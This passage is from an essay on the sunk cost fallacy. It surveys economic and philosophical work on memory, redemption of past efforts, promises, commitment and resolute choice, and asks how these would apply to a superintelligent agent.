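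For example, suppose a project is worth either 60 or 100, starting it costs either 5 or 40, and finishing it costs either 10 or 90, with even odds in each case. If starting costs 5, both kinds of project are worth starting. An investor who later remembers the starting cost but not the project's value can only assume the average, 80, and so refuses to pay 90 to finish. If starting costs 40, only a project worth 100 is worth starting, so the same investor can infer that the project is worth 100 and pays the 90.

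The forgetful investor is therefore more persistent after spending more, which is the best policy given such a poor memory. The policy still leads to mistakes, because some of the projects that cost 5 to start were worth 100, and the investor abandons them if finishing costs 90.

Baliga and Ely show that a high starting cost can also be evidence against continuing. If projects that are expensive to start tend to be expensive to run, a high starting cost suggests lower profits later. Whether the investor should become more or less persistent depends on which effect is stronger.

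Baliga and Ely tested the theory in an experiment with projects of this kind, in which the starting cost carried no information about the finishing cost. When participants could see all the figures throughout, a high starting cost made them less likely to finish. When they had to remember the project's value, a high starting cost made them roughly 20 to 30 per cent more likely to finish. This reversal is good evidence that memory matters. The theory doesn't directly explain the first result, since people who could see everything should have ignored the starting cost. Baliga and Ely suggest that participants had learned from experience to expect further trouble from projects that start out expensive.

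### What a near-perfect memory changes

The memory account mostly doesn't apply to an agent that remembers why it started a project. If it knows what it expected from the project, the amount it has spent adds no information. Past spending would still matter if the agent took over a project from someone else. Baliga and Ely give the example of Lou Gerstner, who became head of IBM in 1993 and continued the restructuring plan of his predecessor, John Akers. They think the plan carried information that Gerstner couldn't get directly. But a newcomer with better evidence doesn't need such clues. Baliga told Quartz that Steve Jobs had clear evidence of what wasn't working when he returned to Apple in 1997 and scrapped most of its products.

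Even an agent with perfect memory has to account for a changing hazard rate (the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that the earlier ones failed), because it is still uncertain about the world. If it remembers every empty drawer, it knows exactly how many are left but not which one holds the document. A highly capable agent might need fewer attempts, since it could often work out in advance which drawer to try. Where it still had to experiment, its willingness to continue should change with the results. Uncertainty about the world also means that option value still matters, and a limited budget matters to any agent that has one.

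None of this helps the man with the $12 football ticket, since the price tells him nothing new about the game or the roads.

### How to detect the fallacy

An ideal agent, like the builder of the two bridges, may persist more after spending more, so that pattern alone doesn't reveal the fallacy. Even detailed accounts may mislead. In the example with projects worth 60 or 100, every investor with a perfect memory who paid 40 to start will pay 90 to finish. Only half of those who paid 5 will, because half of their projects are worth just 60. Someone who had the accounts but not the forecasts would find a strong sunk cost effect, though every investor ignored the starting cost. Baliga and Ely warn that this will happen whenever data measure a project's expected value imperfectly.

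Studies of basketball show how hard the problem is to avoid. In the National Basketball Association's draft, teams take turns choosing new players. Staw and Hoang (1995) investigated whether teams gave too much playing time to players they had chosen early. But early picks are the players teams think are best, so a coach may reasonably keep playing one after a poor season. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, re-examined the data with such explanations in mind, and Gwern reports that they found a weaker effect.

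In *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2015) looked for sudden changes in playing time at draft thresholds, such as the end of the first round. The last player chosen in that round and the first chosen in the next should be about equally promising, but teams have committed more to the first-round player. This is much closer to a fair comparison, but it would still fail if the two players' contracts gave the team different choices later on.

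A theory of what rational players would do can sometimes replace a matched comparison. In penny auctions, people pay a nonrefundable fee for every bid. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* calculates that the expected profit from each bid should be zero in any equilibrium where the auction doesn't end at once. Across 166,000 auctions, however, the sellers' average profit margin was above 50 per cent. Any mistake that makes people bid too much could produce high margins, so the paper also makes predictions about when bidding should stop if players commit the fallacy, and finds that they hold.

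The cleanest test compares two agents with the same prospects, beliefs and resources, but different past spending. An experimenter could give one copy of an agent 200 units of money and another copy 220. Each agrees to start a project before a coin toss decides its fee, then the first pays 50 and the second pays 70. Both have 150 left, and because the coin toss decided the fees, they are not evidence about the project. The experimenter then offers each copy one final attempt, which costs 30 and has a one-in-five chance of paying 120.

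If the copies choose differently, and neither is choosing at random, their past spending must have made the difference, so the experimenter doesn't need to know whether accepting is wise. An agent that adds a tenth of its past spending to the value of continuing would refuse after paying 50 and accept after paying 70. But it would accept after paying either 100 or 120, so the experimenter should try a wide range of fees before concluding that an agent ignores sunk costs. The agents should also agree to start before they learn the fee. Otherwise, those who accepted a high fee would tend to be the ones who expected more from the project.

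If the copies differed, one explanation besides the sunk cost fallacy would remain. The agent might want something from finishing that grows with the amount it has spent.

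## When the past is part of what the agent values

A lexicographer spends thirty years on a dictionary of a dying language and dies with the last quarter unwritten. A younger colleague could finish it in two years, or spend that time writing a grammar, which would be slightly more useful. She finishes the dictionary because she doesn't want his thirty years of work to have been for nothing. If a computer program had produced the first three-quarters in an afternoon, she would have written the grammar.

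The example is invented, but it follows a pattern that the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004). Kelly attacks the view that giving weight to sunk costs is always irrational. People sometimes want the sacrifices of others not to have been in vain, and they can sometimes decide whether those sacrifices were. Kelly calls this redeeming the past efforts, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes.

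The colleague can't alter anything the lexicographer did, but she does settle whether he spent thirty years on most of a dictionary or on a pile of notes. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen (2020) borrows a comparison from the philosopher Arthur Danto. Someone who knew every event of 1618 still couldn't have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on what happened later. The later fighting changed what the events of 1618 amounted to without causing any of them.

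Kelly imagines someone who knows exactly how each of her options will turn out, according to *sunk cost fallacy* (2020), a summary of his paper. This sets aside the use of past spending as evidence about the future, because she has nothing left to predict. But if she wants to redeem past efforts, she still needs to know who worked on what to tell which option would redeem them.

Kelly doesn't try to prove that anyone should have this wish. He holds that no preference is irrational in itself, and he sees no reason to treat this one as an exception. Acting on it can still lead to terrible decisions. In July 2006 President Bush promised not to pull out of Iraq early and let the sacrifice of 2,527 American troops be in vain, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The ‘sunk-cost fallacy’*. People had argued for staying in Vietnam on the same grounds. Kelly can agree with a critic who says it is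 wrong to risk the living for the sake of the dead. But that critic is objecting to how much someone cares about redeeming the dead, which is a different complaint from the one in economics textbooks.

The wish also supports persistence less often than politicians suggest. Carrying on redeems earlier efforts only if the project succeeds, so more fighting in an unwinnable war redeems nobody and adds to the losses. In the earlier example, an agent could pay 30 for a one-in-five chance of 120, and would lose 6 on average. Suppose success is worth an extra R to the agent because it redeems past spending. One last attempt is then worth 0.2 × (120 + R) − 30, which is positive only if R is above 30. If R is a tenth of past spending, the agent should pay only if it has already spent more than 300. The agent that habitually adds a tenth of its past spending to the value of continuing would pay once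 it had spent more than 60, and it adds this bonus even when success is impossible.

Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, finds Kelly's idea interesting but wants a fuller theory of which past actions are worth redeeming. He mentions the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Kelly tends to call the efforts worth redeeming "sacrifices", a term that barely fits signing a baseball player.

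People may also invent the goal afterwards. Kelly cites Gilbert Harman's observation that we often adopt new ends chosen to make our past efforts a means to them. Someone who gives up law after four years of study might develop a passion for legal history.

An agent can redeem a past effort without continuing it. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, describes a man called Ding, whose marriage fails because he never communicates or compromises in a quarrel. He learns from the divorce to handle disagreements better, which later wins him a promotion. Liu thinks Ding's success at work redeems the failed marriage, because it came from learning what went wrong. An agent that cares about redemption in this sense may do best to quit and use what it has learned.

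### Hiding a bad outcome

Kelly's argument works best for sacrifices, and few people would see an unwanted evening at the theatre as a way to redeem one. Ryan Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2019), tries to explain such everyday cases. He imagines someone who bought a $100 opera ticket two weeks ago and would now rather stay at home. She would stay if she had found the ticket in the street, but because she paid for it, she feels some pressure to go.

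The lost money can't be the whole explanation. Suppose she had gone to the box office only to change a $1,000 note, and the clerk had given her nine $100 notes and, by mistake, an opera ticket that looked like the tenth. She would again be $100 poorer and have a ticket, but Doody thinks she would feel no pressure to use it, because she never chose to spend the money on opera.

Doody then introduces "diachronic misfortune" ("diachronic" means "over time"). An agent suffers it when its series of choices leads to an outcome that is worse, by its own standards, than one it could have reached by choosing differently. The opera-goer suffers it if she stays at home, because she could have done that and kept her $100. It doesn't require a mistake, since anyone who makes a sensible bet and loses also suffers it.

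Even so, people don't always feel pressure to persist when quitting would mean diachronic misfortune. A camper rents an expensive raincoat because the forecast is bad, and then the sun shines. He would have been better off without the coat, but he feels no urge to wear it. Doody's explanation is that wearing the coat wouldn't hide his misfortune, because everyone can see the weather. The opera-goer can hide hers by attending, because nobody in the theatre can see that she would rather be at home. On this account, people feel drawn to persist when quitting would plainly show that things had gone wrong and continuing would allow a believable story in which they hadn't.

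Doody argues that people care about such a story because they depend on cooperation and have to choose their partners on little evidence. Someone who has suffered diachronic misfortune has either changed her mind or lost a bet. If she changed her mind, others may find her hard to predict. If she lost a bet, they may doubt her judgement, even if she was only unlucky, because they seldom know what she knew when she made it. Hiding the change of mind or the lost bet therefore helps her find good partners.

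The opera-goer doesn't need to calculate any of this. Doody compares her desire to a taste for sweetness. People like sweet things because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but they like sweetness for its own sake and enjoy artificial sweeteners without the calories. He suggests, though he admits this is speculative, that social evolution gave people a similar desire for a flattering story about their own conduct. They want that story for its own sake, even if no one else hears it. If going to the opera satisfies that desire and nothing outweighs it, Doody sees nothing irrational in going.

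His account fits the man with the $12 football ticket fairly well. It also implies that the man would stop feeling any pressure to go if the blizzard became bad enough, since nobody would believe that he preferred driving through it to never having bought the ticket.

A superintelligence needn't have the history that gave people this desire. Doody considers an ideally rational agent that keeps up appearances only when it thinks others may be watching. He doubts that a community of such agents would cooperate as well as one whose members always cared about appearances. The agents would sometimes misjudge whether they were being watched, and each would know that the others' public conduct was a poor guide to their private conduct. A community therefore has reason to want its members to have the desire, but this doesn't show that any particular agent would acquire it. The desire is also less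 useful to an agent whose reasoning others can inspect. Doody notes that if we could see directly into someone's mind when they made a decision, we wouldn't need to judge the decision by its outcome.

### Promises

Robert Bass, in an essay also called *Sunk Costs*, argues that a complete ban on honouring sunk costs would condemn ordinary practices too. He begins with the usual argument for the ban. Two couples are each halfway to a resort, feel unwell and would rather be at home. One couple has paid a non-refundable $100 deposit, while the other has paid nothing but started with $100 less. Both couples now have the same money, preferences and prospects, so it seems that both should turn back and that the deposit makes no difference.

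The same argument also counts against giving weight to promises. Bass imagines that he has promised to take in a neighbour's post and then falls ill. The effort now exactly balances the annoyance he would cause by not doing it. Someone with the same preferences and prospects who had promised nothing would be indifferent, so by the argument about the two couples, Bass should be indifferent too. Most people would say that the promise should tip the balance. Concern for reputation would often tip it, but not for a promise to a dying person that nobody else knows about, and most people take such promises especially seriously.

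A defender of the ban could say that someone who breaks a promise loses something he has now, his identity as a person who keeps promises. Bass suspects this is a trick, because the couple with the deposit could equally say that turning back would take away their identity as people who honour sunk costs. He sees four options: find a relevant difference between the cases, accept both defences, reject both, or conclude that expected utility theory is incomplete. He has little hope of finding a difference and recommends the last option.

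The two cases clearly differ morally, since a promise gives another person a claim, whereas the couple don't owe anyone a weekend at the resort. But an agent that cared nothing for other people's claims could be just as good at choosing means to its ends. Accepting both defences seems less embarrassing than Bass suggests, because expected utility theory takes an agent's ends as given, so nobody should expect it to rank keeping promises above using hotel rooms.

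Bass thinks the couple should turn back. He defends honouring sunk costs only in activities whose parts gain value from the whole. If a composer abandons a symphony, the chords she wrote six weeks ago become the opening of an unfinished work. Bass thinks this can be a legitimate reason to finish it when the other reasons are nearly balanced. He sees the same pattern in careers and in friendships, where someone who is always ready to leave a friend for a better one is unlikely to have good friends.

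### A superintelligence that likes to finish things

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could share these human attachments to the past or have much stranger ones. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines one that wants only to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. A superintelligence could also want to finish whatever it started, and want this more strongly the more it had spent. Such an agent might plan very skillfully how to finish a project that everyone else thought it should abandon.

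Gallow uses decision theory to study what we can predict about an agent without knowing what it wants. He represents the agent's desires by giving each possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher the better the outcome satisfies the agent. The more rational of two acts is the one with the higher expected utility. His Proposition 1 states that if two acts have different expected consequences, then for each act, infinitely many possible desires make it the more rational one.

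The choice between quitting and paying 30 for a final attempt shows why. If the agent wants only money, it should quit, because paying loses 6 on average. If it also values finishing for its own sake, it should pay when that extra value is above 30 and quit when it is below 30. For any two acts with different expected consequences, either can be the right choice, depending on what the agent values. This is because each act makes some outcome more likely than the other act does, and an agent could care about that outcome above all else.

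Gallow points out that Proposition 1 doesn't refute forecasts about superintelligence, because the forecasters usually claim only that some behaviour is likely. He therefore asks what to expect if an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that we expect every outcome to satisfy the agent equally well, that each outcome is as likely to exceed that expectation by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and that we can't infer how much the agent likes some outcomes from how much it likes others. Under these assumptions, he proves that the agent is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse.

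In the experiment with two copies of an agent, one has paid a fee of 50 and the other 70. If a description of an outcome includes the agent's history, then finishing after paying 50 and finishing after paying 70 are different outcomes. If the agent's desires are drawn at random, the values it assigns to these outcomes are independent. Setting ties aside, the copies would therefore choose differently half the time. In a quarter of cases, only the copy that had paid more would continue, and in another quarter, only the copy that had paid less would.

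We shouldn't expect a real system to have desires like these. Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument, and he thinks it fair to object that training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task. But a forecaster who relies on this objection has added a premise about the agent's goals. Gallow does find some tendencies that hold without such a premise, including a tendency for agents to preserve their present desires. That tendency would protect a desire to finish things as much as a desire for money.

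### What the orthodox reply costs

Someone who holds the textbook view can accept that such an agent is possible and deny that it commits the sunk cost fallacy. Steele (1996) defends that view against the philosopher Robert Nozick and, as Doody notes, distinguishes honouring sunk costs from wanting to finish what one has started. The younger lexicographer now wants her predecessor's work to come to something. She is choosing a good means to that end, and his thirty years matter only because of what she wants. Similarly, Doody imagines a world where unused opera tickets explode. Ticket-holders there would have an excellent reason to go to the opera, but the reason wouldn't be the price they had paid.

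Kelly anticipates this reply and asks his opponents which definition of honouring sunk costs they mean. If it means being more inclined to continue after an investment, as Arkes and Blumer define it, it is common but sometimes rational, because it includes continuing in order to redeem a sacrifice. If it covers only people who have no independent wish to finish, it may well be irrational, but standard examples such as the Vietnam War no longer qualify. Doody agrees, and doubts that people ever honour sunk costs in the narrower sense.

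That doubt seems too strong. A man who counts the 100 he has spent as a cost of quitting but not of continuing has made an accounting error, whatever he values. If he changes his mind when a friend points out the error, he probably had no goal that the 100 served. Someone who wanted to redeem the money would have no reason to change his mind, because he never thought continuing would bring it back.

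The orthodox reply is harder to combine with a prediction. Kauppinen describes a fan who pays $120 to see one band and then gets a free ticket to see a better band on the same night. If he goes to the first concert, we can say that he would rather see the worse band and use the ticket he bought than see the better band and waste it. These preferences are coherent. If an agent's goals can be anything, we can explain every case of persisting or quitting this way.

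Instrumental rationality alone gives us no reason to expect a superintelligence to abandon a bad investment. We also need to know that it wants things like money or paperclips, and that it doesn't care how its past efforts turn out.

Kauppinen thinks there are limits on what it is rational to want. He follows the philosopher John Broome, who argues that a preference between two alternatives isn't rational unless they differ in some good or bad respect. Using the $120 ticket doesn't make buying it a better investment, so the fan is irrational after all. But Kauppinen thinks later actions can make other past events more valuable. He cites Monica Lewinsky, who faced public ridicule over her affair with President Clinton and later worked for victims of online bullying. She said it felt meaningful to give her past a purpose.

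Kauppinen may be right about rationality, but we can't use his limit to predict what a superintelligence will do. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence could be extremely good at pursuing preferences that Broome would call irrational, such as those of the man who doesn't mind agony on a future Tuesday.

A forecaster therefore needs evidence about the particular agent, such as what its designers trained it to do and how it behaves in other choices. Choices made before a project begins are especially useful because they can help distinguish a lasting goal from a habit. For example, before the agent has spent anything, the forecaster could offer it a cheap contract that would stop it for good once it was 100 down. An agent that wants money but knows it has the habit of adding a tenth of its past spending should buy the contract, since it expects to lose another 30 on average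 if it can continue. An agent that has always valued finishing enough to continue at that point should refuse the contract even if it is free.

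## When a known tendency to persist pays

An agent that expects to honour sunk costs can buy a contract to stop itself, but it can also make use of the habit. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) imagines that he thinks he should see more plays and concerts this year, but knows he often won't feel like going out when the evening comes. So he buys tickets early, even though the box office will still have some on the night. Because he hates wasting money he has spent, he goes more often than he otherwise would.

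The lecture became the first chapter of Nozick's book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). In it, he accepts that ignoring the past may be the right rule for making money, but denies that it is a good rule for decisions in general. He argues that a tendency to honour sunk costs can bind a person's later self and convince others that the person will carry on.

### Binding a later self

Nozick takes his account of temptation from the psychologist George Ainslie. People value a reward less the further away it is, and its value to them can rise steeply just before it arrives. A small reward that is close may then seem better for a while than a larger, later one, even though the person preferred the larger one beforehand and will prefer it again afterwards.

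In a numerical version, the concertgoer divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. An evening at home is worth 10 on the night. A concert is worth 80, but its benefits arrive nine days later. A week ahead, the evening at home seems worth 10/8, or about 1.3, and the concert 80/17, or about 4.7. On the night, the evening at home seems worth 10 and the concert only 8, so the concertgoer stays in.

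Nozick sides with the earlier preference because the person prefers the concert most of the time, both before and after the temptation, which makes the preference on the night unrepresentative. He allows exceptions to this rule, and leaves open the case where the temptation lasts longer than the periods before and after it.

If the ticket costs $30 and paying that feels like losing 3, buying it a week ahead is worthwhile. On the night, a person who adds a tenth of past spending to the value of continuing values going at 8 + 3 = 11, and so goes.

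According to Walton's *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* (2002), Steele replies in *Nozick on Sunk Costs* (1996) that buying a ticket early changes the later choice. A ticket-holder gets in free, while anyone else must pay at the door, so the ticket-holder has a better reason to go even if he gives no weight to what he paid.

Steele is right about some evenings. The table shows how much going seems to be worth on the night, compared with 10 for staying at home.

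| How good the concert seems on the night | No ticket, pays at the door | Has a ticket, ignores its price | Has a ticket, adds 3 for its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

When the concert seems worth 12, either ticket-holder goes and the person without a ticket stays at home, as Steele would predict. When it seems worth only 8, free entry isn't enough to make going worthwhile, and only the person who honours sunk costs goes. A gift ticket would separate the two explanations, because it makes entry free without the concertgoer having paid. If Nozick's concertgoer would go with a ticket he had bought but stay at home with one from a friend, he goes because of the price he paid.

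Walton sees a similar mixture in the case of Mary, who buys a $2,000 treadmill because she expects the expense to make her exercise. It may well do so, but having a treadmill at home will also spare her the drive to the gym and the cold weather. Walton thinks her reasoning is sound because she is predicting her future decisions and arranging them to suit her present goals.

Even when the method works as Nozick describes, Steele regards it as using one error to counteract another. That seems fair, and it limits what we can learn from the case about a superintelligence. An agent whose preferences don't reverse as a reward gets closer has no lethargy to overcome. An agent whose preferences did reverse, and that could change itself, would do better to correct how it weighs the future than to keep honouring sunk costs as a remedy. But it should make that correction first, because if the concertgoer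 only stopped honouring sunk costs, he would stay home on more evenings and later regret it.

Nozick also describes a way for past effort to matter that doesn't involve an error. A person who adopts the rule "never eat snacks between meals" makes each snack stand for all the later ones, because breaking the rule once gives her reason to expect that she will break it again. The more effort she has put into keeping the rule, the less reason she has to trust herself with another if she breaks it. Her past effort is evidence about her future conduct, much as the empty drawers were evidence about where the document was.

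### Deterring a rival

An agent with perfect self-control may still want others to think it is stubborn. The Prindle Institute (2022), discussing Nozick's argument, notes that a tendency to honour sunk costs can help an agent convince others that it will do something. Unlike the ticket case, this doesn't depend on any weakness in the agent, so it is the more important of Nozick's two arguments when the agent is a superintelligence.

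A firm has a market to itself, which is worth 50 as long as a rival stays out. If the rival enters, the firm gets −5 if it fights and 0 if it leaves. The rival gets 0 if it stays out, −10 if it enters and the firm fights, and 20 if it enters and the firm leaves.

Once the rival has entered, leaving is better for the firm by 5. A rival that knows the firm always takes the better option at each point will therefore enter, and the firm will get 0. If the rival knows instead that the firm will fight, it stays out, and the firm gets 50. The persistent firm never has to fight, so it never takes the loss of 5.

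The quitter's problem is general. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study someone who demands money under threat but can't commit to carrying the threat out. If carrying it out would leave that person worse off, they can't get any money from the victim.

The tendency to persist helps a firm only if its rival can see it. If a firm would fight to the end but looks like any other, the rival enters and the firm loses 5, whereas a firm that quits gets 0.

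The rival also has to believe that the firm will fight. If it puts the probability of a fight at q, it can expect 20(1 − q) − 10q = 20 − 30q from entering, so it stays out only if q is above two-thirds. But the firm gains 50 from each rival it deters and loses only 5 to each one that enters, so it does better than a known quitter if it deters more than one in eleven.

Finally, the tendency must be hard to fake, because a quitter would also like to pass for a fighter. If any firm could pass for one by issuing a threatening press release, rivals would learn to ignore such threats. The firm needs evidence that is much cheaper for a real fighter to produce than for a quitter, such as a long record of fighting or a decision procedure that the rival can inspect. An expensive display that costs both kinds of firm the same doesn't work. Quitters stand to gain 50 by deceiving the rival, so the display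 would have to cost at least 50 to put them off, and that would use up a real fighter's entire gain.

The argument so far supports stubbornness of any kind. To apply it to sunk costs, suppose the firm habitually adds a tenth of its past spending, S, to the value of continuing. After the rival enters, fighting seems worth −5 + 0.1 × S, so the firm fights if it has spent more than 50. A rival that knows about this habit and sees that the firm has spent more than 50 can work out that it should stay away.

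Walton reports such a case from the social theorist Jon Elster, in which an electronics firm buys equipment to signal to competitors that it is serious about part of the market. But the equipment may also make fighting cheaper. If it turned the loss of 5 into a gain of 3, a firm that ignored its past spending would also fight. The purchase shows the value of honouring sunk costs only if the equipment doesn't change what the firm gains or loses by fighting.

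In that case it is also a poor investment, because the firm with the habit would have to waste more than 50 to protect a market worth 50. The habit is a cheap deterrent only when the firm had to spend the money anyway, for instance to set up in the market.

### Better ways to make a commitment

The main objection to this defence of sunk costs is that an agent can commit itself in better ways. A commitment device is anything that makes a future choice credible to others or binding on the agent. Walton gives Elster's list of these devices, which includes removing options, imposing costs, setting up rewards and creating delays.

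The firm could sign a public contract to pay a charity 6 if it leaves after a rival enters. Leaving would then cost 6 and fighting 5, so the firm would fight, and a rival that had read the contract would stay out. The firm would get its 50 without paying the charity. The contract works whether the firm has spent 10 on the market or 10,000, and it doesn't affect the firm's other projects.

The habit is much cruder, because the amount a firm has spent has little to do with how much it would gain from being committed. A firm that has spent 40 will accept a loss of only up to 4, so it gives up when a rival enters and the deterrent fails. A firm that has spent 1,000 will accept a loss of up to 100, though a willingness to lose 5 would have been enough. It will be just as stubborn about a failing mine that no rival wants, where there is nobody to deter.

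The weakness of a contract is that the parties can agree to cancel it. After a rival enters, the firm could offer the charity 3 to cancel. The charity would gain 3 by accepting and nothing by refusing, and the firm would lose 3 instead of 5. A rival who expected this deal would enter anyway. The contract can therefore deter rivals only if something prevents the firm and the charity from rewriting it.

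A habit doesn't have this problem, because there is nobody to negotiate with. That may be an advantage for people, who can't always find a reliable enforcer and can't rewrite their own motives. Someone who lost the habit without a replacement might get worse deals.

A superintelligence might be able to commit itself more precisely by making it a final goal to honour its earlier commitments, as Bostrom suggests, and letting others verify the change. He presents this as an exception to the rule that agents have reason to keep their final goals, since an agent might gain more from its partners' trust than it loses by changing what it wants. He adds that agents that could change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals with one another.

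Such an agent could promise to fight for one market and no other. Like the habit, the goal works without an outside enforcer. It applies only where the agent has made a promise, so it would give the agent no reason to continue a project it had spent 200 on but never promised to finish. A promise made yesterday would give the agent a reason to begin, even if it had spent nothing.

Bostrom's proposal assumes that others can perceive an agent's goals, but a rival may not be able to verify the goals of an agent much more capable than itself. An agent that can't open its reasoning to inspection must rely on its record. A record of never abandoning large investments might be persuasive, but a record of keeping its word would work better and take fewer resources to build.

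### Keeping a plan and honouring an expense

A firm that keeps to its stated plan to fight and one that fights because it has already spent 60 can both look stubborn from outside, but only the second is letting a sunk cost influence its decision. A commenter on Brian Weatherson's post on sunk costs made the same distinction between choosing a course of action and sticking to it, which many philosophers recommend in some circumstances, and considering past costs at a later stage, which few recommend.

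Walton's account of sunk cost arguments tends to blur this distinction. He first states the argument from waste in terms of effort. If an agent stops now, all its previous efforts will have been wasted, which would be bad, so it should go on. He then replaces this with a version based on commitment, which leaves out waste and cost. In this version, an agent choosing whether to do A should do it because it has already committed itself to A by something it did or said.

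One of Walton's examples shows the difference. Dave and Debbie brought home new rubber bands from Holland for the luggage carriers on their bicycles. When Debbie suggests fitting one, Dave objects that he would have to take the back wheel apart and probably couldn't ride that day. She replies, "Why did we buy the rubber bands in the first place?" Walton points out that she is appealing to their goal in buying the bands as well as to the money they spent. Her question would be just as good if the shop had given them the bands for free.

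Walton concludes that sunk cost arguments are often reasonable, and that we should judge them by the agent's goals, the alternatives and the likely consequences. This helps explain what people mean when they say "we've come this far", but most of the reasonable cases are reasonable because of a goal or a promise that still stands. Walton himself calls the argument a fallacy when the only goal is profit, as when an investor holds on to a falling stock because he has already lost so much on it.

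Walton's most awkward example is a torturer who says he can't stop until his victim confesses, because otherwise all his evil acts would have been in vain. Walton thinks the argument is weak but perhaps not entirely worthless, since the torturer made a commitment by starting. That is hard to accept, because it would mean that merely starting a project, however bad, gives an agent a reason to continue it.

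The experiment with two copies of an agent that differ only in the fee they have paid can test whether the agent persists because of an earlier plan or because of the money it has spent. If both copies planned at the start to make one final attempt whatever the fee, and both keep to that plan, they behave alike. A difference in their behavior would suggest that the fee influenced it.

Keeping to a plan can even make an agent quit sooner because of what it has spent. *Moral Sunk Costs*, a paper on harm and sequential choice, describes someone who decides at the outset that a worthy goal justifies harm up to a certain limit. The person then does a great deal of harm without getting any nearer to the goal. Now the goal is within reach, and the harm still required is within the original limit, but the total would exceed it. If the limit is 100, with 80 already done and 60 still to come, someone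 deciding afresh would favour going on, because 60 is less than 100, but someone who applies the limit to the whole plan must stop, because the total would be 140.

### Single choices or whole plans

These cases involve a disagreement about whether rationality applies to each choice or to whole plans. On one view, an agent should choose the best remaining option at each point. It can still plan ahead, but it must choose only plans that it predicts it will be willing to carry out. The other view allows resolute choice, in which an agent picks the best whole plan and sticks to it. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

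The concertgoer who replans at each step foresees that he would otherwise stay at home, so he buys a ticket early to change his own incentives. A resolute concertgoer decides a week ahead that going is best and goes when the evening comes, so he needs neither the early ticket nor the habit of honouring sunk costs.

McClennen's strongest argument is that resolute agents can do better by their own standards. Suppose a neighbour offers an agent help worth 20 today in return for help tomorrow that will leave the agent 5 worse off. Once it has been helped, an agent that cares only about future consequences and has no reputation to protect won't help in return. A neighbour who expects this won't help in the first place, so the agent gets nothing. A resolute agent gets the help, keeps its side of the bargain and ends up 15 better off.

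The threat to fight a rival is harder to defend than the bargain with the neighbour, because an agent that keeps the bargain is still better off than if it had never made one. If the rival enters despite the threat, a resolute firm fights and ends up with −5, when it would have had 0 if it had made no threat and had left. Its only defence is that its policy was a good bet. One can therefore accept resolute choice for promises and reject it for failed threats, but a rival who knows that the firm draws this distinction can safely enter.

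Doody attributes much everyday honouring of sunk costs to a concern for reputation. Doody also thinks that apparent requirements across time can come from a requirement that applies only in the moment. The agent should choose the available option with the best prospects, given everything it now cares about. An agent that now cares about keeping its word has a reason to keep it, without any special rule about plans. Bostrom's agent also works this way. It can reconsider at every step and still fight, because by then it wants to honour its commitment more than it wants to save 5.

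Neither view supports the habit of adding a tenth of past spending. Resolute choice lets the past matter through what the agent decided, and an agent can decide on a plan before it has spent anything.

### Dropping the goal later

Bostrom's solution works only if the agent still has its new goal when a rival tests it. A firm that can gain 50 by adopting the goal of honouring its commitments might also drop that goal to save 5 after the rival enters. Bostrom would expect it to keep the goal, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.

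Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Predictions about superintelligence usually rely only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

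In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and does nothing on the second day. She worked towards her goal while she had it, and by the second day she no longer did, so leaving the wall half-painted wasn't a failure by her own standards. It seems she wasn't irrational at any time.

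Critics reply that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that she wouldn't finish it unless she went on wanting it. Keeping the goal was so, they argue, a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid her to set herself up to fail at a goal she won't have when the failure happens, because she never fails at a goal while she has it. The critics respond that neglecting a necessary means is what makes someone irrational, whether or not the failure comes later.

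The critics seem to have the stronger argument if Marian's goal is for the wall to end up blue. If she wants that on Monday, she cares what the wall will look like on Tuesday, so judged by her goal on Monday, losing the goal overnight is as bad as losing the paint. Southan and colleagues' argument works better for an agent whose goal only guides what it does at the time, and which doesn't care whether anyone achieves the goal later. Such an agent is possible, but it would be bad at any project that took more than a day.

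The same distinction applies to the firm. If it wants its commitments honoured, including the one about to be tested, it has a reason to keep that goal, because dropping it would lead to a broken commitment. If it only wants to act faithfully while it has the goal, the firm has no reason within that goal to keep it.

Southan and colleagues claim only that a superintelligence could abandon its goals without being instrumentally irrational, not that it will. But a rival deciding whether to enter needs to predict what the firm will want after entry, and proof that the firm wants to honour its commitments today isn't enough for that. The firm might supply the missing evidence by showing that its goal covers its own future conduct, or that it can't change the goal before the fight is over.

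## When thinking is limited

In January 2012, members of LessWrong, an online forum about human and artificial reasoning, argued about whether the sunk cost fallacy would be useful to an AI. The argument followed a short post by lukeprog, *Some potential dangers of rationality training*, which suggested that the fallacy might be good for people. Without it, people might switch whenever a more valuable project came along, leaving "an ever-growing heap of abandoned projects".

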